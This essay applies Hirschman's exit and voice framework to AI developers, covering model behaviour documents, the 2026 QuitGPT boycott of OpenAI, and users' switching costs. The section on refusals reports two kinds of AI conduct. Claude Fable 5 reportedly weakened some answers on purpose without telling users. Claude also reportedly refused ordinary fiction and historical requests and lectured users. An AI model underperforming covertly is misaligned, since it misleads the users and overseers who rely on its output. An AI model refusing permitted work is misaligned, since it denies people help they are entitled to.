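# Exit versus voice as channels for public influence over AI developers

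## What it means to leave a company or to speak up

People who dislike what an organisation does can try to change it through exit or voice. Exit means withdrawing something the organisation needs, such as a customer's business. Voice means telling the organisation, or an authority over it, what should change. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the pair in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) lists later uses in the study of labour, migration, cities and even romantic relationships.

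Exit and voice also describe what the public can do about AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and decide how those models behave. Someone who objects to a developer's conduct can exit by no longer using its products, alone or with others, or by withholding data from it. They can also use voice by complaining, answering a consultation, sitting on an assembly or pressing for a law. Hirschman's book explains a good deal about when each is likely to work, and its best-known case is a railway.

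### The puzzle of the Nigerian railways

In the 1960s Nigeria's state railway ran badly even though it faced active competition from trucks. Trucks won even cargo that ought to have suited rail, such as peanuts that had to travel about eight hundred miles from the north to the ports. By ordinary economic reasoning, a railway in this position should either improve or go out of business, but this one did neither.

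Hirschman explained that the railway could count on the public treasury to cover its losses, so losing freight did not much alarm its managers. The shippers who minded the bad service most, and who would otherwise have complained to the managers and the government, had already switched to trucks. Competition had therefore reduced protest without creating the financial pressure that usually makes competition work. Hirschman thought the same decline would have led to far stronger public pressure for reform if there had been no trucks.

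This one case doesn't show that competition is generally bad for service. The result depends on an owner who covers the losses and on an easy way for the most effective complainers to leave. We can look for both conditions in other industries. For instance, a developer funded partly by investors has some of the railway's protection from the loss of customers.

### How leaving works, and how complaining works

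Suppose a firm's product has got worse for a reason the firm could fix. Some customers leave, income falls, and the managers look for the fault. The accounts clearly show the loss, but not why customers left. A manager who sees cancellations rise by 5% can't tell from the figure whether the price, the product or a news story caused the increase.

For exit to end in repair, Hirschman argued, the firm needs a mixture of customers. Alert ones react quickly when quality drops, and without them management gets no warning. Inert ones don't notice or don't bother, and they go on paying while the firm works on the problem. If every customer were alert, the firm might go bankrupt before it had fixed anything. (This is a slightly awkward result for anyone who thinks consumers should be more vigilant. Exit improves firms only if a good many people aren't paying attention.)

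Customers' exits can also cancel out. If several suppliers are all unsatisfactory, unhappy customers may move among them, so that each firm gains customers about as fast as it loses them and none need lose income. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up essay with the same main title as the book, repeats this point as a reason to value voice, because silent exit conveys little information to begin with and in this case conveys none.

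A customer who complains can say exactly what went wrong, but complaining takes time, and organising other people takes more. Any improvement also benefits everybody, including those who did nothing, so even people who care a good deal may hope that someone else will act. Hirschman suspected that this explains much of what looks like public apathy. Too much voice, like too much exit, can also be harmful, because customers can harass a firm so much that they hinder its efforts to fix the problem.

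The customers who care most about quality tend to leave first when something better is available. They would also have complained the most, and their complaints would have been well informed. Hirschman saw this in public schools as well as on the railways. As a school declines, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses its best critics. Political scientists have since built formal models of how exit and voice affect each other, and they disagree about whether voice has any force without the option to leave.

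Loyalty, the third term in the book's title, is an attachment that makes a dissatisfied customer stay longer than the alternatives alone would justify, and gives the customer a reason to speak up in the meantime. Frey and Schneider quote the book's observation that members grow attached to an organisation in which they have considerable power, or think they do. A company could therefore slow departures by opening a complaint channel that changes nothing.

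By 1974 Hirschman had decided that the book gave voice too little weight, partly because it had treated protest only as a burden. People often find taking part worthwhile in itself when the issue is public. So customers turn to exit when a food product tastes worse, but to voice when the same product becomes a health hazard. Hirschman pointed to American shareholders, whose traditional rule was to sell their stock if they disliked the management. But when universities objected to pollution or racial discrimination by companies whose shares they held, they generally kept the shares and put pressure on the management.

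The essay also considers services where neither the buyer nor the seller really knows what good service looks like, such as day care for small children. Demand for day care arrived before anybody knew how best to meet it, and providers needed detailed information about how they were doing, which they could not get from customers who left without explaining why. The conduct of a chatbot fits this description rather well. OpenAI grants in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models often work on questions to which no single answer will satisfy everyone morally. On Hirschman's reasoning, people would mostly use voice to object to a developer's ethics, and mostly use exit when answers are slow or clumsy.

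Leaving also turned out to be harder than the book assumed, even for people who felt no loyalty. A manufacturer that has taught a supplier its requirements would have to pay to teach them to a new one. Someone who has given a chatbot months of personal context faces a similar but smaller obstacle to switching.

### What an AI developer needs from the public

In Hirschman's simplest case the firm needs its customers' money. An AI developer needs several things, and different people supply them.

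Subscribers and businesses that buy access to the models pay AI developers, but many individual users pay nothing. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) write that about half of Americans use AI daily, mostly through free products, and that the companies have every incentive to follow social media in making money from attention and personal data. A free user who leaves takes no subscription away, and even saves the developer the cost of answering. The developer does lose conversations it might have learned from and attention it might have sold to advertisers. One such departure is a very weak signal, but a few million would be a much stronger one, if only because investors watch the user count.

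A user can also leave without the developer losing much. Frey and Schneider describe a social media user who quits one community in disgust but stays on the platform, which then has a more accurate advertising profile of that person. Likewise, someone who switches AI apps may still be using the same developer's model.

Developers need data from people who aren't their users, since they train models on text and images that others made. They also need staff, who are hard to replace. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. He was back within days. Members of the public have no such threat to make, but they can try to persuade employees.

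The last thing on the list is political permission, the willingness of governments and voters to let the company carry on. OpenAI takes this seriously enough to name keeping its "license to operate" as one of three goals at the start of its rules for model behaviour. People who have never used a chatbot have as much standing as subscribers in whether a company keeps that permission.

### Who decides how a model behaves

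Those rules are an example of a behaviour document, a developer's published statement of how its models should act. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec and first published it in 2024. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. If the public wants a model to behave differently and the developer agrees, the behaviour document is the obvious place to record that agreement.

The Model Spec contains a fairly small set of hard rules, which no user can override, and a larger set of defaults, which apply when the user has given no relevant instruction. The hard rules govern a request for help making a bomb. By default, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write one without first asking the user to justify the business, but the user can ask it to raise ethical questions. Defaults matter a great deal for public influence because they determine what people get when they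 don't think to ask for something else.

A behaviour document describes how a developer wants its model to behave, which may differ from how the model actually behaves. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, and admits that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something else. So a concession, meaning a change in conduct that a developer makes under outside pressure, can appear in the document before it appears in the product, and in principle might never fully appear there. The Spec also covers only the model, not memory features, monitoring, usage policies or decisions about which customers to serve.

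Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec. Dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes, alongside internal findings, policy revisions, and new capabilities and products. OpenAI sometimes seeks public feedback itself. Before the February 2025 revision, it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes.

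In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Roles did not change. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, and users and the businesses that build on its models give directions within them. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them much alike in philosophy and practice.

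*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and says that it directly shapes the model's behaviour. Its credits list five people at Anthropic, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and include thanks to outside reviewers. Anthropic had earlier recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose rules for Claude's constitution and vote on them, according to *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024), though in such exercises the company keeps the right to decide what to adopt.

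### The channels side by side

Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice from effective voice. Affective voice expresses and persuades, and it gets results only if the people in charge choose to listen. Effective voice brings about a binding result through a transparent process. They think online platforms offer a great deal of affective voice and very little effective voice. Public input to an AI developer, such as a vote, is binding if law or the developer's own enforceable rules require the developer to follow it.

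Two channels in the table below are easy to confuse. A consultation gathers opinions from many people, who mostly answer separately. A deliberative assembly brings together a sample of the public, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Cohen and Suzor point out that a company running either one normally chooses which questions to open up and then judges for itself which recommendations are feasible.

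| Channel | Kind | Who can use it | What reaches the developer | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching | Exit | Any user with an acceptable alternative | Lost payment or usage, without a reason | No |
| Boycott | Exit, with voice attached | Users acting together; non-users can only lend publicity | Lost custom and a public demand | No |
| Withholding data | Exit | Users who can opt out or delete; writers, artists and website owners | Less material for training, often without a reason | Only where the law gives a right to refuse |
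| Complaint | Voice | Anyone, though users have the easiest access | An account of a particular fault | No, unless a law requires the developer to act on it |
| Consultation | Voice | People the developer invites, or anyone who answers an open call | Opinions on questions that the developer usually chose | No, unless the developer has bound itself beforehand |
| Deliberative assembly | Voice | The few people whom the organisers select | Recommendations with reasons | No, unless the developer or a law has given them force |
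| Regulation | Voice, through an authority | Voters and organised groups, by way of legislators and officials | A legal duty, with penalties behind it | Yes, where the law applies and someone enforces it |

A channel marked "no" in the last column can still be strong. A developer that loses a tenth of its income has no obligation to respond, but presumably would. A channel marked "yes" may have little effect if the regulator never checks what the developer does.

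### Why the two kinds mix

A person who quietly cancels a subscription uses exit alone. The organisers of a boycott also publish a demand, and they usually tell the company that customers will return if it gives way. For this reason, Hirschman's book treated the boycott as a hybrid of exit and voice. Managers don't have to guess why customers are leaving, and they lose revenue if they ignore the complaint. But organisers have to agree on a demand. Some of the people who cancel that month will also have other reasons, so the developer can still dispute how many cancellations the boycott caused.

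People can combine exit and voice without leaving altogether. Frey and Schneider cite the 2015 revolt at the discussion site Reddit, in which volunteer moderators acted together and the chief executive lost her job. The moderators temporarily closed many of the site's forums to the public while they made their complaints, withholding work that the company depended on without abandoning the site.

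Some protests don't fit neatly into either exit or voice. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. The activists aren't customers taking their business elsewhere, and placing a cone doesn't communicate a proposal.

Voice can also make exit possible. Sanders and Schneier want regulators to require AI services to let people take their personal context to another service, since users are otherwise locked in. Someone who campaigns for such a rule is using voice to make leaving easier.

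## How a boycott puts pressure on an AI developer

A developer facing a boycott can lose in two ways. It can hold out and lose users, or it can give the organisers some of what they want and bear the cost of that. If it looks only to its own interest, it should concede when

*n* · *m* · *t* + *r* > *c*

where *n* is the number of users lost, *m* is the monthly profit margin on each, *t* is the number of months they stay away, *r* is the cost to the company's reputation, hiring and political standing, and *c* is the cost of conceding.

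The developer has to estimate every term, because it must decide before all the losses have arrived. *n* should include only people a concession would keep or bring back. A subscriber who has moved to a rival and likes it better won't return either way, so that loss gives the developer no reason to change its conduct, though it may make other companies more careful. The developer also has to subtract any users the concession would drive away. *c* includes the revenue or freedom the developer gives up, plus the encouragement a concession gives to the next group with a grievance.

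### What 2.5 million boycotters would cost

The best-known AI boycott of 2026 is QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT. In early March, The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported that more than 2.5 million people had pledged to join. ChatGPT's standard paid plan costs $20 a month. If all 2.5 million had been paying that and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million in revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month that spring, so the loss would have been about 2.5% of a year's revenue.

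Far fewer than 2.5 million people cancelled a subscription. That figure included people who had shared a post or signed a pledge, and most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users don't pay for it. In an interview for Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine* (2026), QuitGPT's organisers estimated that there had been a little over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, had not verified the estimate.

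The $20 price also overstates OpenAI's loss, since OpenAI no longer has to pay for the computing that a departed subscriber would have used. Some people come back after a month or two, and others would have cancelled that spring anyway. The last row of this table uses invented but fairly ordinary values for margin and duration to show how quickly the total shrinks.

| Assumptions | Users lost (*n*) | Per month (*m*) | Months away (*t*) | Loss |
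| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in the headline count paid, and stayed away for a year | 2,500,000 | $20 | 12 | $600 million |
| The organisers' estimate of cancellations, for a year | 200,000 | $20 | 12 | $48 million |
| The same cancellations, with a 50% margin and a return after three months | 200,000 | $10 | 3 | $6 million |

At $2 billion a month, OpenAI takes in $6 million in a little over two hours.

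The organisers also told Psst.org that the cancellations had cut $1.5 billion from OpenAI's market value. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, so the figure can't have come from a share price. It is about 31 times the $48 million in lost revenue, so somebody may have multiplied that revenue by the ratio of company value to revenue that investors were paying. The idea is reasonable, because investors in a fast-growing company pay for the growth they expect, and a drop in subscribers can therefore cost the company more in its next fundraising round than in lost fees. But this holds only if investors take the drop as a sign of weaker growth ahead.

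By the time most people heard of QuitGPT, the dispute was about a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). To concede by walking away, OpenAI would have had to give up that revenue and anger an administration that had just punished a rival for being uncooperative. Subscriptions worth $48 million would not have justified this, so *r* would have had to make up the difference. OpenAI instead changed a few sentences in the contract, which meant giving up much less.

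### From political donations to a military contract

QuitGPT began in early 2026 as a protest about money in politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fundraising committee that supports President Trump. The organisers, who describe themselves as democracy activists, thought this should have been a much bigger story. They told Psst.org that when they mentioned it to friends, the friends said they would switch. The organisers say their first Instagram post reached 20 million views.

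In mid-February QuitGPT's website listed many other grievances, from advertising in ChatGPT to the use of an OpenAI model to screen résumés for the immigration agency ICE. But its only condition for ending the boycott was that OpenAI's executives commit to stopping all donations to Trump, Republicans and the industry's political fund. The site suggested alternatives to ChatGPT, including small privacy-focused services and two large rivals, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

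The organisers also thought OpenAI was fragile because it was losing three times as much as it earned, and they hoped a boycott would make it fail. But OpenAI's investors were covering its losses, much as the treasury covered the losses of Hirschman's railway, so a boycott had to worry the investors.

Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense on Friday 27 February, after refusing to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. Many people did not believe the contract would enforce these limits, because it allowed the military to use the system for "all lawful purposes".

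QuitGPT immediately criticized the contract. *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (Euronews, 2026) quoted a statement in which the campaign accused Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of accepting a corrupt deal for profit. On Saturday, Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On Monday 2 March, Altman announced that OpenAI and the Pentagon were adding limits on surveillance. *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (FOX 13 News) reported that demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. This protest could not have caused the change, which Altman had announced the day before.

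The campaign's organisers then added the Pentagon issue to their demands. They said they would call off the boycott only after OpenAI had ended the donations and refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and somebody had verified both. They also turned to larger customers. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that the organisers valued at more than a million dollars a year, which would equal more than 4,000 individual subscriptions.

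In June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, the QuitGPT campaign issued a new statement accusing the company of pursuing short-term gain. Tom's Guide judged in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that the campaign was unlikely on its own to slow AI adoption, and that many users would find deleting ChatGPT about as realistic as deleting Google Search.

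By September the idea had spread beyond OpenAI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called for a boycott of all generative AI because, he argued, the leading labs were taking irreversible risks without public consent. This asks much more of people than QuitGPT, whose supporters could still use any chatbot except ChatGPT. It also weakens the threat to each company, because the customers a company loses don't go to its rivals.

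### Uninstalls, downloads and pledges

The best independent numbers come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use mobile apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day on 28 February. In other words, about four times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. (QuitGPT's organisers have spoken of a rise of almost 600%.)

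These are large relative changes in a number that Sensor Tower didn't publish. If one user in ten thousand normally deletes the app each day, a fourfold rise makes it four in ten thousand. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so even an exact count of uninstalls would not give us *n*.

Active use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but people who use ChatGPT for work or school may well use it less at weekends anyway. Compared with the previous week, the fall was 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the Monday. US visits to the website fell more sharply, by 17% from the previous week, so some of the people who stayed away may previously have used ChatGPT in a browser.

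Claude's gains were easier to see, partly because it started small. It rose from 124th in the US App Store on 28 January to first place a month later. Its in-app subscription revenue jumped by 28% on 27 February and by 25% the next day, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But Lee also notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. Download charts rank apps by new installs, so an app can lead for weeks while most people keep using its larger rival.

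ChatGPT also received more than 5,000 one-star ratings on 2 March alone. A bad review is a form of voice, and a user can leave one without giving up the app.

The campaign's own counts combine different kinds of participation. In mid-February, according to a footnote on QuitGPT's website, the total covered people who had shared something on social media or joined on the site. By 2 March the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, and Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal* (2026) lists cancelling a subscription, sharing a message and registering on the site as qualifying acts. The June total of four million also drew on what the organisers called credible app usage data. The definition seems to have widened as the total rose, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase reflects growth in participation. In the interview with Psst.org, the organisers put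 the total at four and a half million, and their estimate of cancellations is about 4% of that.

The Pentagon deal doesn't explain all of the total either. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* put the count at over 1.2 million while Anthropic was still negotiating with the Pentagon. So nearly half of the 2.5 million that newspapers linked to the deal had joined, or shared something, before the deal existed.

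### Other pressures on OpenAI that weekend

OpenAI announced its agreement on a Friday and a revision on the following Monday. The boycott could have prompted the revision that quickly, because OpenAI could see uninstalls immediately in its own data, without waiting for Sensor Tower's figures. But several other things happened over the same weekend, so the timing alone doesn't show that the boycott was the cause.

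According to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, employees who questioned the deal in public and users who cancelled together got the company's attention. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter, according to the conservative news site Townhall. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards that the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered about new forms of legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. Altman first explained the new terms in an internal post to staff, which he then shared on X. He wrote that announcing the deal on Friday had been a mistake and had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

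Anthropic's refusal added to the pressure on OpenAI. A company that accepts a military contract can usually say that its competitors would have done the same, but OpenAI couldn't, because its closest competitor had just refused and lost a contract as a result. The refusal also gave departing users an obvious alternative. Some of Claude's new users were probably rewarding Anthropic and would have come even without a boycott of OpenAI.

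Meanwhile, the press and outside lawyers were reading the contract and asking what it permitted. Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he then approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the terms, and that the agreement looked at risk unless someone addressed the surveillance concerns. The account mentions no pressure from Congress. OpenAI may still have been thinking about legislators, who can hold hearings and change the law, but there is little evidence that they influenced the company in those three days.

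The revision closed a specific gap concerning personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, which suggests that voice shaped it. No manager could have identified that gap from a chart of uninstalls. Somebody had to read the clause, see what was missing and explain it. Departing users could at most have made the matter urgent.

QuitGPT's earlier demand was for an end to political donations. By late February the campaign had a million names by its own count and had been pressing that demand for weeks, and the organisers were still pressing it in spring. The boycott won nothing on this demand, which it pressed mostly by itself, but saw movement within days on the one that employees, journalists and a rival were also pushing. The comparison isn't clean, because the demands also differ in how hard they are for executives to accept, and executives may care a great deal about where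 their own money goes. I still read it as evidence that exit contributed to the pressure but probably wasn't sufficient.

The organisers come close to saying this. When asked what they had achieved, they credited both public pressure and "internal employee pressure". They also hope that a boycott will give unhappy staff something to cite. If they are right, part of the effect of *n* comes through *r*. The company would give way because its researchers dislike working somewhere that their friends are boycotting, even though the lost subscriptions barely matter.

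### What the amendment changed

The original contract, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), barred the use of the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. People worried that "unconstrained" might permit monitoring with some constraints, and that "private" might exclude anything for sale. Axios notes that this wording would have left location records, browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers open to monitoring.

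Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The language also states that the Department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

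On paper, that is a real improvement over the first version. But the new clauses cover intentional use and deliberate tracking. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the question of what happens when an analyst searches a huge dataset for some other purpose and picks up Americans' records. The new clauses also begin with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which a reader could take as either a further safeguard or a way out. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting messages that week had only raised more questions about what it would be willing to do for the government.

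OpenAI announced no change to the permission to use its system for all lawful purposes or to the terms on autonomous weapons. It had argued from the start that the system could not power such weapons, because it would run only in the cloud under OpenAI's safety controls.

By the parties' accounts, OpenAI gave up very little. OpenAI presented the wording as a clearer statement of what both sides had always meant, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the new text proved the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. Both had an interest in saying so. If they were right, though, *c* was close to zero and even mild pressure would have satisfied the inequality, so we can learn hardly anything from the concession about how strong the boycott was.

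### What other boycotts have achieved

Brayden King, who studies social movements and companies at Northwestern University, has done some of the best work on which targets give way. For *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he collected boycotts of American companies that major newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005, and compared the companies that conceded with those that held out. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got more media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been slipping. King has put the share of nationally reported boycotts that win some concession at about a quarter. (The rate for all boycotts is presumably lower, since most never reach a national newspaper.)

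In later work on share prices (2011), King found that a target's stock fell by up to about 1% for each day of national press coverage. He generally thinks boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's image and usually have little effect on sales, which in the terms used here means that most of the pressure comes from *r*.

OpenAI partly fit this description in February 2026. It was getting heavy press coverage and its reputation was already under attack, but its revenue wasn't falling, which should have made it less likely to concede, based on King's evidence.

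King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell studied 221 boycotts in *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013) and found that targeted companies publicise more of their good works, especially when the boycott gets a lot of attention. This repairs some of the damage to *r* without incurring *c*, so a company that can do it cheaply has less reason to concede.

Online enthusiasm can be a poor predictor of what people buy. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells beans and other Latin American foods, praised President Trump at the White House. Trump's opponents called for a boycott and his supporters for a "buycott", in which people deliberately buy more. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu compared social media posts with the purchases of a large panel of households in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023). The posts heavily favoured the boycott, but sales rose by 22% and then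 returned to normal within three weeks.

First-time buyers, disproportionately from strongly Republican counties, produced most of the increase. Goya's core customers were Latino households, and the rest of the country had bought little from the company, though many people had opinions about it. The researchers could not detect a boycott among Latino households. They suggested that these customers were attached to the brand or could not easily find a substitute.

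Bud Light's experience was very different. In April 2023 conservatives began boycotting the beer after it ran a small promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. The same three researchers found that purchases over the next three months were about 28% below the same months of previous years. Comparing with earlier years can't separate the boycott's effect from a gradual decline in the brand, but such a large, sudden drop is hard to explain any other way. Bud Light soon lost its place as the best-selling beer in the United States.

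The company put two marketing executives on leave. Some gay bars then stopped selling the beer because the company had not stood by Mulvaney, an example of how a concession can lose users.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted QuitGPT, thinks boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he gives Bud Light as an example and points out that cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds. I think these qualities help, but they aren't enough. The Goya boycott also had a single target, and most shoppers could easily buy another brand of beans, but it didn't have many objectors who were already customers. The Bud Light boycott did, because many of the beer's drinkers were conservative.

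QuitGPT's organisers believed that ChatGPT was vulnerable to a boycott because its users skew young and progressive. The 2% weekly fall in US users was much smaller than Bud Light's 28% fall, though the first figure measures a week of use and the second measures three months of purchases. Switching is also easier for a beer drinker, who loses nothing by changing brands, than for someone with a year of conversations in ChatGPT.

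### When users leave because a model refuses

So far the people leaving have wanted a developer to be more careful, but exit can just as easily pressure a developer to be less careful, as Anthropic found in 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology visibly handed risky requests to a weaker model. Deep in a 319-page safety document, Anthropic also disclosed that Fable would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Researchers found the passage within hours and were furious. They included critics of Anthropic's closed approach and safety experts who usually take its side. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by the next day the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

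Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so it can hardly have been worried about losing the affected subscriptions. It still gave way at least as fast as OpenAI had in March, though no organised boycott backed the complaint, which is another reason to doubt that OpenAI needed a boycott to make it give way.

The concession was also partial, because Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals. The change may even have led to more refusals. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it adjusted.

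Complaints about refusals continued into the summer. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a columnist who writes fiction described asking Claude to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, even after the columnist repeatedly explained that this was fiction. When the columnist started a new conversation with the same prompts, Claude wrote the scenario without objection. Claude also resisted a question about the historical influence of Zoroaster.

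The columnist was considering switching to Gemini, which seemed more consistent and better value, but had stayed with Claude because it was better at following and remembering long discussions. A later attempt to provoke refusals produced only one in about half a dozen chats. The column is first-hand evidence of refusals leading a user to consider leaving, and of how much annoyance a regular user will tolerate.

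Others did leave. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected comments that heavy users of coding tools posted on the discussion site Hacker News in August. Several described cancelling Claude or the coding tool Cursor and moving to OpenAI's Codex or the Chinese model DeepSeek. They mainly complained that they ran out of paid usage too quickly. Refusals made this worse, because a model used up part of the allowance even when it declined a request and lectured the user. The AI Downside exists to document complaints about AI, and a week of forum posts doesn't show how many people left or which complaint made them leave.

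Leaving over a model's refusals may be a more dependable form of exit than a political boycott. A refusal interrupts the user's own work, and switching may fix the problem immediately, without anyone having to organise anything. Someone who leaves over a Pentagon contract gets the same answers as before from a different company and has to hope that enough others leave too. If developers responded only to lost customers, they would probably hear far more from people who find their models too cautious than from people who find them too reckless.

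A developer also has to satisfy people other than its users. The Android Authority columnist suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards to reassure the US government, which had accused Fable 5 of being a security risk and could do the company more harm than a few dissatisfied novelists could. Anthropic later narrowed its biology safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company had started with a very broad filter so it could release the model sooner, while it worked on a more precise one. If Anthropic had always meant to relax the filter, departing users deserve little credit for the change.

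Sometimes a developer has almost no room to concede. In August, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would invisibly watermark their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Users promptly posted that they were cancelling, but Adorno (2026) points out in *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* that the other major developers would have to follow the same rules. To win those users back, Anthropic would have had to break European law or stop offering the affected models in Europe.

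## What it costs users to change AI provider

Whether an annoyed user actually leaves depends on more than the annoyance. The Android Authority columnist who disliked Claude's refusals stayed because Claude followed long discussions better than Gemini did. In general, a dissatisfied user moves to a rival when

*w* · *d* + *q* > *s*

where *d* is how far the rival differs on the disputed behaviour, *w* is how much the user cares about that behaviour, *q* is the rival's advantage in general quality (negative if the rival is worse), and *s* is the switching cost. Switching costs include everything a user loses or must spend by moving, in money, time, stored context and habit.

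Users bear most of *s* once but benefit from a better provider every month, so we have to add up the left side over the time they expect to need such a service. Suppose someone would pay $3 a month to escape a chatbot's needless refusals but considers the rival $1 a month worse in other ways. If switching takes an evening that they value at $30, the switch pays off only after 15 months. Few people plan that far ahead for a chatbot, so this person would probably stay and complain. If they already used the rival every week, *s* might be only $5, and switching would pay off within three months.

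It follows from the condition that the user stays as long as *d* is no larger than (*s* − *q*) / *w*. If the rival is equally good in general, a developer that doubles the switching cost can fall twice as far behind on the disputed behaviour before this user leaves. Users who care a lot about that behaviour have a large *w* and leave first, much as the parents who cared most did at Hirschman's declining schools.

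### How switching costs change what firms do

The economist Paul Klemperer listed several kinds of switching cost in a 1995 survey of the theory. Customers may own equipment that works with only one supplier. They may have to close one account and open another, learn a new product, or give up a loyalty discount. They may also worry that an untried brand will be worse, or feel attached to the old one. Most of these have an equivalent for AI users.

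A firm whose customers can't easily leave has two conflicting incentives, as Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain in their 2007 handbook chapter *Coordination and Lock-In*. It can charge existing customers more, or it can keep its price low to attract new customers, who will later be just as stuck. If it can tell new customers from existing ones, it will do both, offering a low price at first and raising it later. If it has to charge everyone the same price, that price depends largely on how many customers are new. In a fast-growing market, the need to attract new customers also protects existing ones from higher prices.

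The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's advertising, usage limits and any conduct that users dislike, because these make it worse for users, as a higher price would. The AI market is still growing, but more slowly. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a July brief from a company that estimates app use, reported that growth in daily users worldwide had slowed for five months in a row. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early that year. This may be a sign that it had started to seek more profit from its existing users, but any company with its losses might do the same.

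### Where the cost comes from

An assistant with memory keeps notes on a user's preferences and projects and draws on them in later answers. A user who switches has to explain these again to the new assistant. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, the business-school researchers Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026) give the example of a professional who has spent months teaching Claude a writing style. This person might well turn down a slightly better competitor. Old conversations are also useful as an archive, although a user who keeps a free account can still consult them.

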